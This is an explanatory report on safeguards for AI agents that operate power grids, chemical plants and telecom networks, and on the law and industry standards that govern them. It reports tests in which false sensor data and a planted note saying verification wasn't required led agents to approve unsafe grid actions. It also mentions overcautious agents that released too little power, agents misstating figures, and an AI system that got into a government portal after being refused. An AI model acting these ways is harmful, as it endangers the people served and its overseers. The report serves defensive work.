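After a short circuit on a major power line, automatic switches typically disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. A language model takes longer than that to produce one sentence, so an agent can help plan work in advance but can't respond to the fault.

Grids and plants have protection that works independently of the main controller. On a power line, a protective relay opens a switch when it measures too much current. In a chemical plant, a safety system with its own pressure sensor, logic and valve can shut down the process whatever the main controller is doing. An agent should have no access to these systems, for the same reason it should have no account on a telecom operator's separate management network.

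This protection limits damage but doesn't necessarily keep the service running. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. A wrong command can therefore cause a blackout even if every relay works correctly.

### How a power-flow calculation checks a command

Routers send traffic where their tables tell them to. Electric power divides itself among all available paths according to the physical properties of the lines, so opening one switch can overload a line far away. A power-flow calculation predicts how the power will divide. In its simplest version, called DC power flow, the flow on the line between substations *i* and *j* is

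*f*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ · (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ),

where *b*ᵢⱼ measures how easily the line carries power and *θ* is the voltage angle, which describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each substation. The power entering each substation must equal the power leaving it. Software solves these equations for the angles, calculates every flow and compares it with the line's rating, the most power it can safely carry.

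Suppose identical lines, each rated at 120 megawatts (MW), connect substations A, B and C. A power station at A supplies 100 MW to a city at C. The direct line from A to C carries about 67 MW, and the longer path through B carries the other 33 MW. An agent proposes to open the line from A to B for maintenance. The direct line would then carry all 100 MW, which is below its rating, so the command passes.

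The command fails a stricter test called the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep supplying power if any one component fails, such as a line, transformer or generator. The city could previously have lost any one line and kept its supply, but after the change a failure of the direct line would black it out. To check for this, software applies the proposed change to a model of the grid, removes each remaining component in turn and repeats the calculation.

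DC power flow ignores voltage limits, so operators also use a fuller calculation called AC power flow. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that uses power-flow calculations to look for voltages more than 5% from normal and lines loaded above 100%. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds excessive voltage at two points, then lowers generator settings and repeats the calculation until no violations remain. This trial and error is harmless in a simulation, but on a live grid the excessive voltage would reach equipment before the agent corrected it. A gate therefore has to check every step, as it does with routing changes.

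An agent also shouldn't decide which failures to test. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) found that agents struggled to identify the "most critical lines". They missed one whose loss made it impossible to run the grid within its limits, which often means a potential blackout. A broader search would have found it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the fewest steps of the four agents tested but missed a critical failure.

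*GridMind* (2025) gives its agent a tool that runs a complete N-1 analysis, but the analysis runs only if the agent calls the tool. An operator can instead make the analysis a fixed part of the gate. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) propose a test that covers failures of two components at once. Separate software recalculates the results, and agents lose points for reporting that an unsafe grid is safe.

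### What tests of grid agents found

Three studies compared results with and without a gate. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) used a small standard test grid with 14 substations. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) used a digital twin of Greece's transmission grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations.

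| Study | Main checks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafy | DC power flow, line and generator limits | 421 of 500 proposals under attack ran and were unsafe | 0 of 500 |
| Mylonas and colleagues | Whitelist, step limit and human approval | All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it | No rule broken in 1,416 runs |
| Xia | Voltage, using independent meters | 8 of 330 unsafe requests caused a violation | 1 of 330 |

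Rafy's result is the least informative about real agents, because the proposals came from a program set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. The same grid model determined both which actions were unsafe and which ones the gate should block, so the zero shows only that the gate followed its own rules. A format check stopped none of the unsafe commands, and a filter for suspicious text stopped about half.

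Rafy then tested the gate with incorrect line ratings. When the lines' true ratings were 20% lower than the gate assumed, it accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. With a 5% error, it still accepted 10%. Such errors are plausible because a line can carry less power in hot weather. Rafy's gate also has no N-1 check, so it could approve the maintenance command in the three-substation example.

The Greek system tests control over the agent more than the physical safety of its actions. The model can only choose approved tools and fill in their inputs. Other software enforces the rules and adds 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. Each approval works once and only for the exact tool and inputs the operator saw, much like the fingerprint in Guarded Commits.

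One of its rules would also be useful in telecom. Software inserts every number in the agent's answer directly from the simulator's results, so the model can't misstate how heavily a line is loaded. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the simulator's results supported the numbers in only 39% of answers. The rules don't check whether the grid could withstand an approved action, so an operator would also need a power-flow gate.

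### When the gate and the agent share false data

Xia tested what happens on a power grid when every safeguard relies on the same false reading, a problem that earlier sections described with traffic counters and collectors. On sunny days, solar power can push a local grid's voltage too high, so operators cap the output of some installations. The agent decides whether to relax those caps. A request to relax them is safe if the voltage stays within 5% of normal everywhere on the grid.

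An ordinary gate estimates the current voltage, partly from the solar equipment's own reports, and adds the predicted rise. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the solar reports, it approved 95% of unsafe requests, even though it included a standard test for bad data.

Xia's gate also takes readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker doesn't control. At each chosen meter *j*, it requires

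*y*ⱼ + Δ*v*ⱼ ≤ *V*ₘₐₓ,

where *y*ⱼ is the measured voltage, Δ*v*ⱼ is the predicted rise and *V*ₘₐₓ is the limit, 1.05 times normal. Suppose the false reports suggest a voltage of 1.030, the meter reads 1.043 and the predicted rise is 0.012. The ordinary gate calculates 1.042 and approves the request. Xia's gate calculates 1.055 and rejects it.

The gate can then apply a quarter or half of the change and compare the grid's response with the prediction. This helps when the operator's records are wrong, such as when they list a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases. In those cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, while Xia's gate approved 12%.

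Under the original attack, Xia's gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, but it also rejected 22% of safe requests when the data was correct. Every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit, so everyday work would probably produce fewer false alarms. Attackers who designed their false data around this gate got 20% of unsafe requests through.

How the gate uses the meters also matters. Xia compared this voltage check, without the trial step, with an ordinary gate that included the same four meter readings in its estimate. When both were set to reject a similar share of safe requests, the ordinary gate approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, while the voltage check, which kept the readings separate, approved 8%. The false solar reports outweighed much of the meter evidence in the ordinary gate's combined estimate.

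The study also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as the agent. Even without a gate, they usually read the independent meters, and false solar reports alone caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. But after someone planted a note saying verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The gate would have stopped all three approvals.

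Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested solar power in safe cases with correct data. A simple program that treated the estimate as correct released 96% with Xia's gate in place.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the checker as a tool. They used it in 93% to 100% of cases when it was optional, and making it mandatory didn't reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations were ones the checker had missed. But a script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was mandatory. Operators can't be sure that every future agent will choose to check, so the mandatory check is still worth having.

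### Simplex, shielding and control barrier functions

Checking a command before execution may not be enough in a plant, because a permitted setting can become dangerous while it is in force. For example, if an agent controls the flow into a chemical tank that overflows at 10 metres, a permitted flow rate can still overfill the tank if it continues for too long. Control engineers have developed methods that keep checking as conditions change.

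The Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The agent runs the tank normally, while a monitor watches the level. If the level gets too close to the limit, the simple controller takes over and closes the valve. The switch has to happen early enough for this to work. If the level can rise by 2 centimetres a second, the valve takes 30 seconds to close and the monitor checks every 5 seconds, a cautious switching level is

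10 − 0.02 × (30 + 5) = 9.3 metres.

Shielding removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. Engineers calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state, taking later consequences into account. Suppose the tank's pump raises the level by 0.6 metres a minute at half speed and 1.2 at full speed, and must run for two minutes once started. From 8 metres, full speed would bring the level to a safe 9.2 metres after one minute but an unsafe 10.4 after two, so the shield offers only half speed or off.

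The calculation becomes difficult for a large plant. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to list, so engineers have to simplify the model or shield only part of the plant.

A control barrier function adjusts commands continuously. It uses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive while the plant's state *x* is safe and zero at the limit. A command *u* is allowed only if

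d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*(*x*),

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under that command and *α* is a positive number that engineers choose. In words, the plant may approach the limit only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and it may not cross the limit.

For the tank, *h* is 10 minus the level. With *α* = 0.5 per minute, the level may rise by up to 1 metre a minute at 8 metres, but only 0.1 metres a minute at 9.8 metres. If the agent asks for 1.2 metres a minute at 8 metres, the filter reduces this to 1.0, the nearest permitted value. This simple version assumes the flow changes immediately. If the valve takes 30 seconds to respond, the model has to include that delay or the tank could overflow.

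Xia points out that Simplex and shielding assume the monitor receives the true state. A control barrier function also needs accurate readings. If the level sensor got stuck reading 8 metres, all three methods could let the tank overflow. A separate float switch that closes the inlet at 9.5 metres could still prevent the overflow, if the valve closed fast enough.

There is less evidence about language-model agents in plants than in grids. Xia cites NRT-Bench, in which attackers used long conversations to make teams of language models lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room. Mylonas and colleagues report that added guardrails helped some of the models more than others.

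### Why telecom networks often lack a suitable model

To calculate d*h*/d*t*, engineers need equations for how the plant changes by itself and how it responds to commands. They often write these as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) · *u*,

where *f* describes the plant's own behaviour and *g* the effect of the command. For the tank, both follow from the flow in and the flow out. Shielding needs a similar model to predict later states, and Simplex needs one to prove that the simple controller can always recover in time.

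Telecom networks are harder to describe this way. Sharma points out that the safety limits in these methods come from the system itself, such as a physical constraint, while telecom limits also depend on the time of day, the number of subscribers and regulation. Phones also react to changes in ways the operator doesn't control, as when they repeatedly tried to register after KDDI's outage.

Many telecom systems also lack a simple safe state. Closing the inlet stops the tank from overflowing, but switching off a cell can block emergency calls. A telecom operator can still use the Simplex idea by letting a conventional script take over when an agent approaches a limit, but the operator usually can't prove that the script will keep every service safe.

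Some parts of a telecom network are easier to model, such as link loads and the queue of phones reconnecting after an outage. A limit on reconnections works much like the barrier on the tank, but its accuracy depends on knowing how often phones retry.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

In the guidance, published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, citing unreliability and invented information. They use "safety" to mean physical safety, so the warning doesn't rule out an agent that summarises maintenance records. It is less clear whether the warning covers a proposal to switch a power line, which could be routine or could endanger a crew.

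The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, where they can work on data exported from the plant. They recommend sending this data outwards without giving the AI system permanent access to the plant's network. They also advise operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
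- test AI systems away from live equipment first, and later with real hardware in the test;
- train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own observations;
- give the AI system its own identity in the logs.

Human involvement has limits here too. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Their advice is voluntary and based more on engineering judgement than on measured failure rates. Xia's results suggest that newer agents can be careful with suspicious data, but a 2% violation rate without the gate is far too high for decisions that could injure someone.

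The document's version history lists no revision. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced companion guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and other agencies. The new guidance covers mainly office and business IT and refers readers to the earlier document for OT. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. It also recommends human approval before any high-impact action, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions need approval.

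### Which safeguards transfer

| Safeguard | Does it transfer? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Action whitelist | Yes | The list must exclude safety systems and their settings |
| Validation before execution | Yes, often in a stronger form | Physical equations can predict the result, if ratings and records are correct |
| Risk scoring | With changes | Possible irreversible harm should be enough to require the strictest check |
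| Human approval | For planned work | Nobody has time to approve a response to a sudden fault |
| Staged rollout | Partly | An operator can raise output in steps but can't half-close a switch |
| Rollback | Only partly | It can restore a setting but can't repair a burnt-out transformer |

Sharma's score would need this change, because an irreversible action adds only 2 of a possible 21 points.

Rollback also needs caution. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tests an agent's actions in a sandbox and automatically reverses those that fail. It describes this approach as suitable for critical infrastructure, but its experiments used standard test networks, so they can't show whether real equipment would survive until the reversal.

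Even a perfect power-flow calculation wouldn't protect a crew repairing a line, because switching the line back on might be the best action for the grid. Crews usually rely on a physical lock that holds the switch open and on cables that connect the line to earth. An agent should have no way to release the lock, and only the crew should remove it, after everyone is clear.

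## What do law and industry standards require, and who is responsible?

Network operators must already keep their networks secure and report serious outages, whether a person, a script or an agent caused them. The EU AI Act will add duties on human oversight and logging from December 2027, but only for agents that count as high-risk, and many telecom agents probably won't. Industry documents cover agents in more detail, but following them is mostly voluntary.

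### Which network agents are high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places some of its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The uses that can make a system high-risk, listed in Annex III, include serving as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks, which has led to a common claim that any agent running such a network is high-risk.

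The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined "safety component" in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

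The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, places several telecom uses outside the high-risk class. They include managing trouble tickets, predicting network load and optimising the network. The rest of this table applies the Act's wording to other agents:

| Agent | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts trouble tickets or predicts load | Not high-risk | The Commission sees no direct safety function |
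| Saves energy, but only on cells that overlap with others | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is efficiency, and a mistake would rarely block emergency calls |
| Saves energy and can switch off any cell | Unclear | Its purpose is efficiency, but a mistake could cut off a valley's only emergency service |
| Reroutes emergency calls when a gateway fails | Probably high-risk | Its purpose is to protect people |

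The unclear case depends on how much the consequences of a failure count. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reads the Commission's guidance to mean that these consequences alone can make a system a safety component. But the idle-cell agent did its job correctly with incomplete information, and the Act doesn't settle whether that counts as a malfunction. An operator that takes the valley's cell off the action whitelist makes the agent safer and strengthens its own argument that the agent isn't high-risk.

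The Commission's examples for power grids classify two systems differently, although both only advise people. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. One that warns the control centre of a likely outage isn't, because it is only one precaution among several and a false warning causes no outage. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, so an operator can't avoid the duties just by adding an approval step.

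The Commission's draft applies this high-risk category only if a national authority has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from another law firm, McCann FitzGerald. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a national operator but not at a small regional one. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have been designated, but they can require a compliant system in their purchasing terms.

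These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, two months before the new definition became law. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission is also monitoring proposals to expand the class to systems that are integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, which could cover many more telecom agents.

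### Human oversight and the approval step

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
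- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, which here is the operator, to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every command from a network agent. Limits set in advance, monitoring and a working emergency stop might be enough for an agent in a fast control loop. Stopping the agent in a "safe state" could be harder, since a halt midway through a repair can leave customers without service.

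A formal approval step probably doesn't satisfy Article 14 if reviewers can't judge what they approve. An engineer who sees only "optimise cell 4" and a traffic counter has the authority to refuse the command but too little information to interpret it correctly. Telling her about automation bias would meet one item on Article 14's list but might not change her decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved even an obviously dangerous command.

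The Act sets no minimum share of harmful commands that reviewers must catch. An operator could argue that it complied by training its staff, showing them the relevant facts and giving them time to decide. Its case would be stronger if it had also measured how many planted errors they caught. Technical standards may define effective oversight more precisely, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties.

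If an agent isn't high-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply. The operator must still take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended Article 4 doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Under the AI Act alone, an operator could therefore run a low-risk energy-saving agent with a meaningless approval step or no approval step.

### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under other articles, providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

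Article 12 doesn't list what a network agent has to record. A log might show that the agent locked cell 4 at 2 a.m. but omit the tool results it had read and the fact that it had never opened the coverage map. Investigators would need both, and the model version, to explain the decision.

### When the duties begin

The amendments moved the start date of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

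A system already in use before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system intended for use by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, so an operator that introduces an agent in one region in 2027 could extend the unchanged system to other regions in 2028 without taking on the new duties.

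The exemption may not last long for language-model agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying models. RAN Guardian, for example, runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google has released newer versions since the agent went into service. If RAN Guardian were high-risk, changing its model after the deadline might count as a significant design change. The amendments don't specify how to treat such an update, so an operator should record what changed and how it tested the new version.

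### Security and outage reporting

Other laws apply to an outage regardless of how the AI Act classifies the agent. In the EU, the main one is the NIS 2 Directive. According to the industry associations ETNO and GSMA, it now contains the telecom security rules that used to be in the European Electronic Communications Code. NIS 2 requires operators to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. Senior management must approve the security measures and oversee their use.

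An operator must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must state whether the operator suspects a malicious act. This could be difficult if an agent followed a false explanation in a log, because the operator would first have to find out who wrote it. The final report must give the likely root cause, and identifying it depends on good records of the agent's decisions.

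In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission's long-standing rules measure many outages in user-minutes, the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage. A mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. An agent that cut off 30,000 customers for half an hour would reach that threshold:

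30,000 × 30 = 900,000.

The operator must notify the Commission within two hours of discovering such an outage, file an initial report within 72 hours and file a final report within 30 days. Outages that affect 911 centres can be reportable under separate criteria.

Neither set of rules specifies which commands an agent may issue. Both give operators a reason to prevent outages and to be able to explain them, but a regulator may never hear about a harmful command that affects few people. For example, if an agent switched off the valley's idle cell, the shutdown might go unreported until someone there couldn't make an emergency call.

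### What the industry standards cover

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has published TS 28.105, a specification for managing AI models. It covers training, testing, deploying and running a model, including how to measure its performance and switch it off. The specification has no common step for checking each decision before it changes the network, and Sharma's Guard Rail Validation is meant to add one. Like other 3GPP specifications, TS 28.105 binds a company mainly through contracts or through laws that refer to it.

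The O-RAN Alliance's security analysis covers threats to AI in open radio networks, such as poisoned training data and altered models. Protecting against these attacks wouldn't help the idle cell, where nobody has tampered with the model or its data. The analysis also doesn't define which commands an agent may issue or when a person has to approve them. It isn't law, but operators can require suppliers to follow the Alliance's security specifications.

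The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association led by mobile operators, published a report on agents in 2026. According to Fierce Network's *NGMN*, the report calls for every agent to have a provable identity, a narrow role and only the privileges it needs. An agent should keep the same identity throughout its life so that its record stays attached to it. The project's leaders, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, consider identities optional for a trial with one agent but essential on a live network with several. NGMN doesn't know how many operators already use them. Operators don't have to follow the report's advice.

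Reindl and Klas also warn that a spending limit can disable an agent. A company can tell a software engineer who has used up the month's AI budget to stop using it, but cutting off an agent responsible for keeping services running could affect customers. Before setting a hard spending limit, an operator therefore needs a way to continue without the agent.

TM Forum is working on how operators can prove that an agent behaved as intended. Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. He mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. TM Forum's work is an industry initiative and creates no legal duty.

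The agent's own account of what it did would be weak evidence, because an agent can misreport its actions. The executor's log and the device's records are better evidence, especially if the agent can't alter them. Proof that an agent stayed within its limits still wouldn't show that the limits were right.

### A draft for agents that act without approval

The most detailed of these documents is *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, which maintains NETCONF. It sets out rules for agents that repair routers, switches and similar devices without approval for each action. Smith and Palin both work for Arrcus, a maker of networking software. The draft doesn't cover agents that only advise or that work only from a management system without direct access to devices.

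An agent under these rules starts with repairs disabled and a practice mode switched on, and an operator has to change both settings before it can act. It may use only actions that appear in both the developer's catalogue and the operator's list. Smith and Palin also propose specific limits:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs an hour | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
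| Irreversible repairs to one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Attempts at one problem before calling a person | 3 | 5 |

Before each repair, the agent must save the target's current state. After the repair, it takes new measurements, and if the problem hasn't improved, it reverses the change and calls a person. It must stop making repairs if it loses contact with the language model, can't notify staff or can't write to its log. It must also stop when two or more critical alarms suggest that the network's routers are recalculating their paths. People would therefore have to handle many of the worst outages themselves and would still need the skills to do it.

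The rules forbid some actions whatever the operator's settings, including changes to route filters and to management network access. The ban on route filter changes would have stopped an agent from making the change that brought down Rogers. The agent also can't carry out repairs in which each step depends on the last, such as moving traffic off a link, repairing it and moving the traffic back.

The draft sets no cumulative limit for the whole network, so if each of 1,000 routers had its own agent, the default would allow 5,000 repairs an hour. The pause during critical alarms might slow a spreading mistake. By default, the draft would also let an agent switch an interface on or off, so a device that people depend on for emergency calls would be safe from this only if the operator had listed it as protected.

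The draft is more specific than Article 12 about records. It requires records of the full prompt and response, the state before and after each repair, and whether a person approved the repair, and it recommends keeping them for at least 365 days. It has no legal force. It was a first version, submitted for information and not as a standard, and according to its own dates it expired by late September 2026. An operator can still copy its rules into a contract or an internal policy.

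### Operators and vendors

In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, representatives of the equipment makers Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung argue that operators must stay in control of agents by setting their policies, permissions and risk limits. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa goes further and says operators should own the loop in which an agent reasons, acts and observes, as well as the agent's tools, memory and guardrails.

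This division makes sense because the operator knows which cell serves the valley and which outages its customers can tolerate. It also suits the vendors, since the company that sets the limits is likely to take much of the blame when those limits are wrong. Nokia and Ericsson both said that liability for an outage caused by an AI system depends on the design, the contract, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts of the incident.

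Regulators may act against the operator first, even when a supplier did the work. Nokia was upgrading Optus's firewalls when emergency calls failed on the Optus network, but Australia's regulator took Optus to court. That case did not involve an AI agent. An operator may still be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract.

To set good limits, operators need vendors to tell them how the model fails, when it changes and what its logs contain. Nokia's Oguz Sunay warns that operators could become locked in to whoever controls the models, policies and network data behind an agent's decisions. A locked-in operator would formally set the rules but might be unable to check how the agent applied them or switch suppliers.

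The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company that supplies its model, covering the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. This applies even to suppliers of free, open-source general-purpose models.

An operator can also become the provider, for example by adapting a general-purpose agent to reroute emergency calls. The original provider must then normally supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the operator would take on the provider's duties without the help it needed to meet them, so it should check for such a restriction before buying the agent.

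If an agent isn't high-risk, the operator has to secure this help in its contract with the vendor. The contract should require notice before the model changes, time to test the new version, and access to complete logs. Under NIS 2, the operator may have only 24 hours to say whether it suspects an attack, so the contract should also require the vendor to hand over the logs within hours of an outage.
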